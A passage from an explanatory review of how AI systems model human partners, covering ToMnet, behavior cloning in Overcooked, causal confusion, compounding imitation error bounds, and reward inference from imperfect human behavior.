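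ToMnet trains on many different agents. Its weights encode what those agents have in common, which serves as a prior, and the numbers it computes for a particular agent serve as the updated belief about that agent. For very simple agents, which each chose moves at random with their own fixed probabilities, its predictions came close to the exact Bayesian answer.

In another test, agents walked through a grid with four objects. Most went for their favorite, but a fifth of them were penalized so heavily for walking that they generally took the nearest one. After being shown an agent's long trip to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would head for orange again from anywhere in the grid. After being shown a short trip to a green object, it mostly predicted that the agent would take whatever was close. ToMnet made the same kind of inference as inverse planning without being given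 a planner.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also adapted a psychological test of whether children understand that others can be wrong. An agent saw its favorite object, then walked away to complete a subgoal. While it did so, the objects sometimes switched places. If the agent couldn't see the switch, it headed back to the old spot. ToMnet, which received the whole grid, predicted this behavior, though it overestimated how much distant changes would affect the agent.

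A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) argues that a later variant of ToMnet passed false-belief tests mostly by recognizing patterns, since about 10% of its training data consisted of false-belief scenarios. The paper also notes that the variant needed millions of recorded paths. The objection about pattern recognition applies less to the original ToMnet, which gave similar predictions even when its training included no switches. However, it may have learned only that agents rarely react to things far away. All the agents were artificial, so the tests don't show how well ToMnet would predict people.

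Later models differ in how much their designers specify in advance. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet to teams with several members. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that estimates which of a fixed list of intentions an Overcooked partner has, such as fetching an onion. The designers wrote the list, and the game supplied the correct answers during training. Theory of mind and neural networks can therefore be combined, and it is more useful to compare models by how much their designers assume.

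| Model | Designers supply | Training supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann planner | possible goals or reward features, a planner, an error rule | β and the feature weights |
| Ni and colleagues' network | a list of intentions | how behavior reveals each intention |
| ToMnet | separate parts for lasting character and current state of mind | what both consist of and how they affect actions |
| Overcooked clone | 64 inputs and a rule for getting unstuck | which action follows from which inputs |

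### Training a partner against a clone

Carroll and colleagues trained an AI teammate by putting the finished clone inside the game. At each step, the simulator passes the state to the clone, samples an action from it, applies that action together with the AI's, and returns the new state and the reward. The clone is therefore part of the AI's environment, as the cooking pots are. Reinforcement learning makes the AI more likely to take actions that lead to more soup, which moves it toward a best response to the clone. If the clone usually goes for a dish when a soup is ready, the AI learns to fetch onions. Carroll and colleagues got the best results by starting with self-play and gradually replacing the second copy of the AI with the clone.

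The trouble is that reinforcement learning also exploits the clone's errors. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, point out that a best response may find odd moves that happen to make the clone play slightly better but would only confuse a person. They therefore had the AI choose the action with the highest

Q(a) + λ · log π_BC(a)

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value, π_BC(a) is the probability the clone gives it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on unusual moves. With λ = 0.1, a move that people make once in a thousand times has to be worth 0.62 points more than one they make half the time. The resulting AI beat a plain best response in games with expert players, but it also had a better human model and searched ahead during play, so the penalty's own contribution is unclear.

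A best response also gets little practice in situations the clone rarely creates. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes people playing with Carroll and colleagues' published agents in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. When the person left plates on several counters, the agents, including those trained with a clone, stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, tried starting each training game from a state recorded in a human game. Agents trained with clones then did better on most types of hand-written tests of unusual situations, and their average reward did not fall.

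### Learning the brake light instead of the reason to brake

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard. A light there comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the recorded braking very well by checking the light, but when it drives the car itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never starts. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to learn from the pedestrian in the road, and it drives well.

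Memory can cause the same problem, because people usually keep doing what they were just doing. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in a realistic video game. Adding the car's recent path to the inputs reduced prediction error on held-out driving from 0.99 to 0.83. But the car then covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although that number varied widely. Held-out prediction error doesn't reveal this failure, because the previous action in held-out recordings still comes from a person.

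How much this matters for a human model depends on how the model is used. In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) discuss a network that models other drivers and learns to predict braking only once the brake lights are on. The lights are real evidence of braking, so the prediction is correct, but it comes late. Sun and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the network's capacity, since a large network can represent many rules that fit the data, and training tends to settle on an easy one. The problem can be worse if the model serves as a simulated partner, because its own past actions become its inputs, as in de Haan and colleagues' example.

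The simplest remedy is to hide the misleading inputs some of the time. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system trained with the car's past positions removed from half of the examples. De Haan and colleagues found that hiding inputs at random helped in some tasks but was not enough. They then let the network act using different subsets of the inputs and kept the subset that earned the most reward. In two simple control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of attempts.

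Selecting inputs by reward suits a robot better than a human model, because it favors inputs that make the model play well, and a fallible person may use different ones. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses recordings of where people looked to guide the network toward the relevant parts of an image. Combining it with an earlier method that hides whole objects at random worked better than the earlier method alone. Gaze seems more promising for human models because it gives evidence of what the person attended to, whether or not they acted well.

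*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) has the network learn which inputs matter while it learns to act. This method outperformed both the same kind of network without this step and training with randomized scenes. But its image encoding has 153,600 numbers, too many to try every subset. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes several earlier remedies as heuristic or specific to one environment. Most of this work also measures how well the clone performs a task rather than how well it predicts a partner.

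### Clones that get stuck or play worse than people

A memoryless clone that walks into a wall receives the same input at the next step, so it gives the same probabilities. If it assigns a 95% probability to walking forward, it will take 20 steps on average to try anything else. A person would notice after one or two. The Overcooked rule for acting at random ends the loop but doesn't make the clone better at recognizing obstacles.

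Larger clones have similar problems. In *Moving Out*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents carry furniture-like objects through narrow passages in a physics simulation. One agent was a clone that used a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. It often held on to an object that it should have passed to its partner. Kang and colleagues added a step in which the agent draws four candidate actions, predicts the result of each and picks the one that brings the objects closest to the goal. Together with more varied training data, this reduced the rate of failed handovers from 80% to 34%.

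Even clones that don't get stuck often score below the average of the people they imitate, as Hu and colleagues note. One reason is that small errors lead to unfamiliar states and further errors, which the theory of imitation makes precise. Another is that a network may fail to reproduce moves that people find by thinking ahead. Hu and colleagues' Hanabi clone averaged 19.72 out of 25 when paired with itself. They combined it with a search that estimates the value of each move:

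P(a) ∝ π_BC(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

This is Boltzmann choice with β = 1/λ, multiplied by the clone's own probabilities. Suppose the clone gives move A 60% and move B 40%, and the search scores B one point higher than A. B's probability then rises to 42% at λ = 10, 64% at λ = 1, and 99% at λ = 0.2.

Hu and colleagues used this rule to generate new games and trained a new network on them. The new network takes λ as an input, so it can represent players of different skill. It scored 21.81 at λ = 10 and 22.66 at λ = 1. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that, with a suitable λ, search of this kind matched or exceeded the best earlier predictions of expert moves in chess, Go, Diplomacy and Hanabi. Prediction accuracy falls when λ gets too small, so a stronger model isn't always a better model of people. In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues similarly improved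 their clone by self-play, with a penalty for departing from its original predictions. They report that it played better than pure imitation while staying human-like.

### One clone for many people

If half of all people walk around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network trained to imitate them that outputs a single direction may learn the average and walk straight into the obstacle. A network that outputs a probability for each direction avoids this, but without a memory it may choose left at one step and right at the next, which no real person would do.

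In Moving Out, Kang and colleagues tested how well clones work with new people. They recorded 36 participants, divided them into two groups and trained separate clones on each group. Pairs of clones from different groups completed 21% to 33% fewer of their deliveries than pairs from the same group. The drop was smallest for the diffusion clone, which can represent several distinct ways of acting. Kang and colleagues then created more varied training data by splicing together recordings in which one person moved almost identically but the partner did something different. With this data and the prediction step, the drop was 14%. This full method also did better than the diffusion clone in tests with 32 real people.

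Knott and colleagues couldn't collect enough games per person to train a separate clone for each one. Instead, they trained 20 clones on the same data from different random starting weights and gave the AI a memory so that it could infer which kind of partner it had. These changes improved its average reward and its scores on the tests of unusual situations, even though the clones differed only by chance.

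*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) instead trains one model with an adjustable code for playing style. Varying the code produces many partners, including some whose styles fall between those in the data. The paper reports that a single clone covers only part of the range of human play, and that AIs trained with the generated partners did better with real people.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) adds an adversary that searches for the generated partners with whom the AI does worst. The adversary can choose only partners that the generative model can produce, whereas an unrestricted adversary could block the serving counter. This method also improved results with simulated and real partners.

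More variety among training partners helps only if the AI can adapt to it. Ni and colleagues show this with a game in which one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it with one of four actions. Each pair of agents develops its own code. A single AI trained with all the signalers did fairly well when there were few of them, but as their number grew it settled on one compromise strategy. Ni and colleagues therefore group similar partners, train a specialist for each group and use the intention network to choose among the specialists. In Overcooked, this method beat a single best response, and its advantage grew with the number of training partners, though all of these partners were simulated.

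### People who adapt to the AI

Carroll and colleagues' clone doesn't adapt to its partner, so an AI trained with it can't learn to benefit from a person who adapts. In an Overcooked study described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played repeatedly with an AI gradually took over more of the deliveries, but the team's score stayed about the same.

A clone with a memory can represent some of this, but if its data comes from games between people, it learns how people adapt to each other. They may adapt differently to an AI with unfamiliar habits. Carroll and colleagues suggest recording new games with the current AI, retraining the clone on them, and repeating the process. Each round requires new participants.

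*NestRL* (2026) tries to do without human data. It trains agents in levels, each against fixed partners from the level below, so that an agent can learn how its behavior affects an adaptive partner's. Because the partners are fixed, the agent and its partner can't develop conventions that only they understand. The agents coordinated better with adaptive artificial partners and with people in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. The adaptive partners did not come from human data, and the paper leaves partner models based on people to future work.

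*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews 50 works. The person and the AI adapted to each other in only seven of them, and neither adapted in 23.

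## What theory says about data, error and inferring goals

Small errors can lead a clone into unfamiliar states, where it makes more errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how quickly these errors can add up.

Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. A clone picks a different action from the person with probability ε, averaged over the states the person visits. The clone's total cost then exceeds the person's by at most εT².

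The proof is simplest for a person who always does the same thing in the same state. Until its first error, the clone passes through the same states as the person and pays the same costs. The error probabilities at the T steps average ε, so they add up to εT, and the chance of an error by any given step can't be higher than that. After an error, the worst outcome is an extra cost of 1 at every step. Each of the T steps therefore adds at most εT to the expected cost:

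extra cost ≤ T · εT = εT²

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is also the largest possible loss over 100 steps, so here it guarantees nothing. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) accordingly gives the bound as the smaller of T and εT². A clone can do this badly. If it always errs on the first step and never again in states the person visits, its average error is 1%, but if that first mistake is irreparable, the loss is the full 100. If the clone instead has a 1% chance of error at every step, and mistakes are irreparable, the average loss is about 37.

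### Training on the states the clone visits

The bound improves if ε measures the clone's error in the states that the clone itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, imagine that the clone acts for the first few steps and the person then takes over. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the person acts from then on. Extending the clone's turn by one step adds at most u times the chance of an error at that step. Over all T steps, this gives

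extra cost ≤ u · εT

With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the bound is 1 instead of 100. If the cost counts the steps on which the clone departs from what the person would have done, u is at most 1. For other costs, u depends on how easily the person could recover from a mistake. A cook who puts an onion on the wrong counter can recover in a few steps, but a driver who goes over a cliff can't recover at all. When mistakes are irreparable, u can be as large as T, and the bound is εT² again. The two bounds also measure ε in different states, and an error rate of 1% may be harder to reach in the clone's own states than in the recorded ones.

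Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, a method for collecting data on the states the clone itself reaches. The current clone acts, the person labels each state it reached with the action they would have taken, and the clone retrains on all the data so far. This labeling is awkward for human models, because people may not know what they would have done in the middle of a fast game. Carroll and colleagues suggest recording new games between people and the current AI, which is more natural. These games cover the situations that the AI creates, but not those that the clone's own mistakes create.

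Both bounds matter most when a clone serves as a simulated partner for many steps. If it only predicts a real person's next move, the person's actual move determines the next state, so the clone's errors don't build on each other. Its predictions can still get worse when a new AI leads the person into unfamiliar situations. Neither bound covers that change, because both assume that everything except the clone stays the same.

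### When errors compound less, or more

The εT² bound limits how much reward a clone can lose at a given error rate, but it does not give the number of recordings needed to reach that rate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that fewer are needed than researchers had thought. Earlier analyses measured error by counting wrong actions. If the clone is instead trained to minimize cross-entropy and applies the same rule at every step, the bound on its lost reward for a fixed number of recordings grows only in proportion to T. In tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to the length of the task, clones did no worse on longer tasks.

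This result assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly and that the expert always does the same thing in the same state. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues prove that growth with T² can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. People vary, so models of people fall under this harder case. The experiments used trained AIs as the experts.

How fast a clone's errors compound also depends on the kind of action. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors compound fairly mildly when the clone chooses from a list of actions, as in Overcooked, but can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) constructs a case in which the error of a clone that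 sees only the current state can double at every step. Predicting several actions at once slows this growth, and so does predicting each action from an earlier state.

### Why optimization finds a model's errors

When an AI trains against the clone, the AI's actions influence which states come up, so it may no longer meet the clone's mistakes only by chance. A clone with an average error of 1% might be right in 99% of the recorded states and always wrong in the rest. If the AI spends the whole game in those few states, the clone will be wrong every time.

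Reinforcement learning tends to go there because it favors whichever plan scores highest with the clone. A plan can score well because it is good or because the clone is more helpful than a person would be. In the cooperative game described earlier, a joint plan scores 8 if the person plays their part and 1 if not, while working alone scores 4. Suppose there are 20 versions of the joint plan, and people play their part in each 40% of the time. Every version then scores 3.8 on average, so the AI should work alone.

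Now suppose the records contain only five attempts at each version. There is an 84% chance that, in at least one version, people played their part at least four times out of five. A clone that copies these frequencies makes such a version look worth at least 6.6. The AI chooses it and earns 3.8. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the 20 is likely to be too high by chance. More recorded attempts at each version would reduce the problem, and more versions to choose from would make it worse.

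A structured model has few parameters, so it is less likely to pick up chance patterns like these. But an AI can exploit the model's false assumptions, and more data may not correct them. Suppose that in a Boltzmann model with β = 3, braking for a merging car is worth 5 more to the other driver than not braking. The chance that the driver doesn't brake is then about e^(−15), or 3 in 10 million. If a crash counts as a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from cutting in is 0.0003 under the model, so an AI that relies on it will cut in to save a second or two. If 2% of drivers aren't looking, the true expected loss is 20.

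Lowering β to about 0.78 would give the correct 2%, but that value would also predict that drivers choose an option worth 1 less than the alternative almost a third of the time. The underlying problem is that the model has no parameter for attention.

### One behavior, several possible goals

A clone can correctly predict that the commuter in the earlier example will take route A again, but the prediction doesn't show whether the commuter prefers route A or just doesn't know that route B is shorter.

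A structured model infers what a person wants, but the result depends on the decision process it assumes. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, discusses people who skip physical therapy. They may be short-sighted or see little reward in recovering. Both causes lead to the same behavior, but an assistant should respond differently to each.

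For example, suppose a session takes 1 unit of effort today and its benefit comes later. One person values the benefit at 10 units but discounts it by 30% for each day of waiting. Another values it at 1 unit and discounts it by only 1% a day. The table shows what the benefit is worth to each of them today.

| Person | Result comes in 10 days | Result comes in 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 0.28, so skips | 4.90, so goes |
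| Sees little reward | 0.90, so skips | 0.98, so skips |

In this example, watching people in a second situation separates the two explanations. Nofshin likewise recommends combining data from several environments. But the example works only because it assumes that both people plan perfectly except for their discounting.

### The argument that behavior can't separate reward from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without any such assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, whatever process turns the reward into behavior, so the person's policy is π = p(R). To rule out a lack of data as the cause of the problem, they suppose that the AI already knows π completely, including what the person would do in every state.

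Even then, any reward at all fits the behavior. For every R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π.

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They then list three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

| Planner | Reward |
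|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward is | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

A few lines of code are enough to build each of these from π. Any explanation of π must contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much shorter than these.

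A sensible explanation also predicts the same behavior if the person's goal and their way of choosing actions are both reversed. A chess player who wants to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who wants to lose and is very bad at losing. The reversed explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so favoring simpler explanations hardly helps to rule it out. An assistant that accepted it would work against everything the person wants.

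Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of human bias would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgments can change over time. Nobody has found a simple way to derive people's goals from their behavior, despite a very long search.

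This part of the argument is weaker. A sensible explanation can be very complex without being more complex than the behavior it explains. If behavior comes from goals and imperfect planning, the shortest program for π might contain those goals and that planner, and the absurd explanations would then be slightly longer. The argument would also seem to show that physicists can't separate the laws of nature from the starting state of the universe. But this objection doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, because simplicity would at best favor the right goals over their exact opposite by a few symbols of code, which is too little to rely on.

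The result matters a great deal for an assistant that has to work out what someone wants. Such an assistant needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. The result matters little in Overcooked, where the AI knows the reward and can treat departures from good play as mistakes. It doesn't limit prediction, because every explanation that fits produces the same policy π.

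### Learning how people plan

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) examines how little an assistant can assume about a person. It first assumes that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the person's behaviour in every task would also fit someone who has the opposite reward and plans to minimise it. The paper therefore also assumes either that the person is close to optimal or that the AI knows the reward in some of the tasks.

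When rewards are known, a neural network first learns how the person turns them into actions. The AI then holds the network fixed and searches for the reward that would make the network produce the person's behavior in a new task. Shah and colleagues tested their methods on simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning how a person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was far smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network that only approximates planning. They concluded that agents would need something between full flexibility and built-in knowledge of human biases.

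*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and also relies on tasks with known rewards, but it leaves out the planner and trains a model to infer rewards directly from behavior. With or without a planner, someone has to supply the correct rewards for the training tasks, and those rewards serve as a normative assumption.

### How far a wrong human model distorts the reward

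No model of human decisions will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small or a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that both can happen.

Their negative result covers tasks with continuous actions. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person who would be most likely to take exactly those actions, and whose behavior is as close as they like to the assumed model in every state and for every possible reward. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible value.

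In an example from Hong and colleagues, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. A reward parameter θ near 1 makes high numbers better, and a θ near 0 makes low numbers better. The person picks 1, so the AI infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people whose θ is almost 0 wildly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The choice is then evidence for a θ near 0, even though the interval is so small that this error hardly changes the overall distribution of choices. They consider such cases unlikely in practice, since the error has to occur exactly where the data happens to fall.

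Their positive result is

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · excess cross-entropy

The excess cross-entropy, compared with a perfect model's, is calculated for the true reward and averaged over the states the person visits. The average on the left is over the datasets the person might produce. Since the bound is on the squared error, halving the guaranteed limit on the reward error itself requires cutting the excess cross-entropy to a quarter of its value.

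The result needs two conditions. First, exactly one reward must fit the data best. Second, both the person's policy and the assumed model must be strongly log-concave, which means that the log-probability of any action, plotted against the reward parameter, curves downward everywhere, with minimum curvature c. Roughly, once an action starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. In a small maze from Hong and colleagues that breaks the second condition, going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

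They also bound the excess cross-entropy for particular biases, but these bounds can be very loose. For example, in a task with five actions and rewards of up to 3, if the model assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the person's is 0.90, the bound is 1,200. Random guessing among the five actions would give an excess of at most about 1.6.

The experiments are therefore more informative about typical cases. In three grid mazes, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, the AI had to infer where the player was trying to land. Some simulated players misjudged the engine's power, and others were still learning. In all these tests, when the error in the human model was small, so was the error in the inferred reward.

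Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The researchers trained a clone on the combined recordings and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the AI's model step by step from near-optimal play toward the clone, the inferred landing spot became more accurate. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the AI had only one number to infer and its model moved straight toward the right answer. Research on human behavior can't be expected to improve models so directly.

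Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that real data rarely identify a single reward and that the distance between two rewards is a poor measure of error. For example, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for reaching a goal lead to opposite behavior despite being close, and rewards of 1 and 100 lead to the same behavior. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two rewards rank all possible policies, and find that by this measure a very slightly wrong model of the human can lead to a very wrong inferred reward.

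The two papers are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask what a designer can guarantee, while the experiments by Hong and colleagues show what happened with a handful of plausible biases. How much misspecification is tolerable also depends on the choice of model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of misspecification, whereas a model of perfectly optimal behavior tolerates none.

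### Mistaking short-sightedness for preference

A robot with a wrong human model can end up with a worse estimate of what someone wants than it had before watching them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed this in *Human irrationality* with simulated people, because a real person's true reward isn't available to check against. They created biases by changing one part of an optimal planner at a time, such as how far ahead it looks or the probability it assigns to good outcomes. A simulated robot then observed the simulated person's behavior and updated its probability for each possible reward.

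When the robot treated the biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were often very poor. In some cases, watching the person on average lowered the probability it assigned to the true reward, so it would have done better to keep its initial probabilities.

In one example, a person crosses a small icy grid with holes to avoid and two rewards, one near the top and one near the bottom. The person plans no more than four steps ahead, so they detect only the bottom reward and head for it, however large the top one is. A Boltzmann-rational person would go to the bottom only if its reward were not much smaller than the top one. A robot that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational therefore concludes that they don't care much more about the top reward, even though they chose the bottom one because they hadn't looked far enough ahead to detect the other.

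The robot could avoid this mistake with an imperfect model. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, as when the robot confused people who ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps with people who discount later rewards too steeply.

A robot often learned more about a person's goals when the person was biased than when they were perfectly rational, provided it modeled the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging in traffic, with four possible rewards that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward was, so the robot learned almost nothing about the reward. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake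 if speed mattered enough, and merged otherwise. From this driver, the robot learned about half of what there was to learn about the reward.

These results support modeling human biases, provided the AI can compute with the more realistic model. Nofshin reports simulations of an AI that encourages people to stick with difficult tasks. People discount the future hyperbolically, so their preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer. But planning exactly with hyperbolic discounting takes too much computation, and the AI learned better policies with exponential discounting, which is less realistic, than with an approximation of hyperbolic discounting.

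### When a flexible reward becomes imitation

Giving a structured model a more flexible reward can fix it if it is too simple, but a model with an unlimitedly flexible reward becomes an imitator.

The method of Ziebart and colleagues matched 22 average feature counts in the taxi data. If a designer instead provides a separate feature for every combination of state and action, the model can match all the averages only by taking each action in each state exactly as often as the person did, which is imitation. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proved a general version of this in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). If nothing limits or penalizes the complexity of the reward, learning a reward and planning with it gives the same behavior as directly matching how often the person visits each state and takes each action there.

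It is easy to write down a reward that does this. Set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes it:

R(s, a) = log π(a | s)

If each action's reward is the log of the probability that the person takes it, the trajectory version of the Boltzmann model with β = 1 reproduces the person's policy, because the exponential of the summed rewards is the product of the original probabilities. For example, if someone presses "interact" 70% of the time and moves up 30% of the time, the rewards are −0.36 and −1.20, and their exponentials are 0.7 and 0.3. Planning ahead adds nothing because the reward already contains the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's second absurd explanation, in which the person is rewarded for doing whatever they do, is the same idea without the randomness.

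In practice, matching how often people visit each state still differs from behavior cloning because it requires running the model in the environment and correcting it when it drifts into states people rarely visit. This addresses the compounding errors described above, but it needs a simulator and much more computation.

The model loses its ability to predict behavior in new situations. If a designer moves the pot in Overcooked, a planner with a reward for delivering soup will carry onions to the new location, but a reward for pressing "interact" on one square will still favor the old location. The planner helps only if something restricts the reward, such as a short list of features or a requirement that one reward explain behavior in many kitchens.

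## Driving experiments with simulated people

A structured model's assumptions about people are always somewhat wrong, and with real people, nobody knows exactly how wrong. Researchers write a simulated person's decision rule themselves, so they can make a structured model exactly right and then break one assumption at a time. They can also work out which data would help a network most, and the robot can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. Such experiments show how a given error affects each method, but not which errors a model of real people would contain.

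Swamy and colleagues used simulated drivers to compare a structured theory-of-mind model, a black-box network and model-free learning. The 2019 version of their study lists Rohan Choudhury first, with Choudhury and Gokul Swamy as equal contributors, so later papers often cite it as Choudhury et al. The 2020 revision lists Swamy first, uses a different driving task and reaches partly different conclusions.

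### The merging task

In the 2020 task, an autonomous car has to merge into the lane of a simulated human driver. It gets the highest reward by merging ahead of the driver, who then has to slow down. It can also let the driver pass and then merge behind them, which takes longer.

The 2019 version sets out the driver's decision rule. The driver plans five time steps ahead and weighs five concerns: keeping away from the other car, keeping away from the lane edges, moving forward, avoiding harsh acceleration and steering, and staying on the road. The driver also knows what the autonomous car is planning, which a real driver would not, and responds with

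u_H*(u_R) = argmax R_H(u_H, u_R)

Here u_R is the autonomous car's planned sequence of actions, u_H is the driver's, and R_H is the driver's total reward. The driver responds to u_R with u_H*(u_R), the actions that maximize R_H. The autonomous car then looks for the plan that maximizes its own reward, R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)). Its plan appears twice in that expression because it affects the reward both directly and through the driver's response.

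The structured model uses the same rule as the simulated driver and has to learn only the weights on the concerns. The black-box model is a small network that also receives the autonomous car's plan as an input. Both models feed the same kind of planner, and both started with training on a driver who was alone on the road. Swamy and colleagues then gave the network one of three kinds of data:

- Recorded data came from drives in which the other car simply held a constant speed near the driver. The structured model also learned from these.
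- On-policy data came from the autonomous car's own drives. It drove with its current network, added the driver's responses to the data, retrained and repeated the process.
- Idealized exploration used drives that the car would have planned if it had known the driver's true rule. No real designer could collect this data, but it shows whether the right data would be enough to fix the network.

The model-free method was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

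### Results when the assumptions were right

With the structured model, the car merged ahead even before the model had learned from any interaction between the two cars. With recorded or on-policy data, the network never learned to do this. With idealized exploration, it eventually earned about as much reward as the structured model but needed roughly ten times as much data. Swamy and colleagues note that even then, the car waited on average for the driver to pass.

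PPO needed several orders of magnitude more data than the other methods and still did worse. The comparison was uneven because the other methods could plan with a model of the cars' physics, while PPO had to learn everything from experience. PPO also explored by adding random noise to its controls, which rarely produces a maneuver as precise as a merge.

Before either had data on interaction, the structured model and the network made very similar predictions, but they differed in how those predictions changed with the autonomous car's plan. Suppose both predict that the driver will hold 25 meters per second if the car stays in its lane. If the plan is to move over, the structured model predicts that the driver will slow to 20 to avoid a collision. The network was trained only on a driver with nobody to react to, so it still predicts 25. A planner that relies on the network therefore predicts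 a crash and delays the move.

The structured model had this head start partly by luck. Its weight on avoiding collisions came out above zero, although nothing in the initial data required that. With a weight of zero, it would have predicted a driver who ignores other cars. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the structured model would have failed in the same way as the network if it had started from a different point and the recorded data had contained no influence.

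### The exploration trap

The failure of the on-policy network is more surprising, because retraining on the robot's own experience is a standard remedy for compounding errors, the problem behind the εT² bound. But retraining improves the model only in situations the robot encounters. If the model predicts that the driver won't yield, the car never tries to merge ahead, so it never records a driver yielding. The model can become very accurate about drivers who pass a waiting car and still be wrong about how they would respond if the car tried to merge.

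The cooperative game from earlier shows how long this can last. With a person who would cooperate 90% of the time, the joint plan is worth 7.3 points on average, compared with 4 for working alone. An AI that starts with an estimate of 20% values the joint plan at 2.4 points, so it works alone. It never sees how the person responds to the joint plan, so after a thousand rounds its estimate is still 20%, and it has earned an average of 3.3 fewer points per round than the joint plan would have given it.

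The opposite mistake corrects itself. An AI that expects 90% cooperation from someone who cooperates 20% of the time will try the joint plan, see it fail and soon switch, although on a road that failure may be a crash. An AI that learns only from its own choices therefore tends to lose excessive optimism about a partner but can remain too pessimistic.

This problem does not arise in every driving task. In the 2019 version, the autonomous car started behind the driver and put ten times as much weight on moving forward. Its best strategy was to stay near the middle of the lane and press the driver to make room. The on-policy network almost matched the structured model there, though it needed about a hundred times as much data. This is probably because a car with so much weight on moving forward gets close to the driver whatever its model predicts, and so collects data on how it can influence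 the driver. A car that can earn a reasonable reward by waiting does not collect such data unless it plans to. In the revision, Swamy and colleagues remark that random predictions can be as useful as accurate ones in a task like the 2019 version.

One solution is to choose some actions for the information they provide. In Dragan's account, a robot car with a structured model nudges toward another driver's lane to find out whether the driver is attentive, because an attentive driver would brake and a distracted one would continue. The nudge has a predicted benefit only if the model predicts both reactions. If a network predicted no reaction from anyone, the nudge would have no predicted benefit, and a designer would need to add some other kind of exploration.

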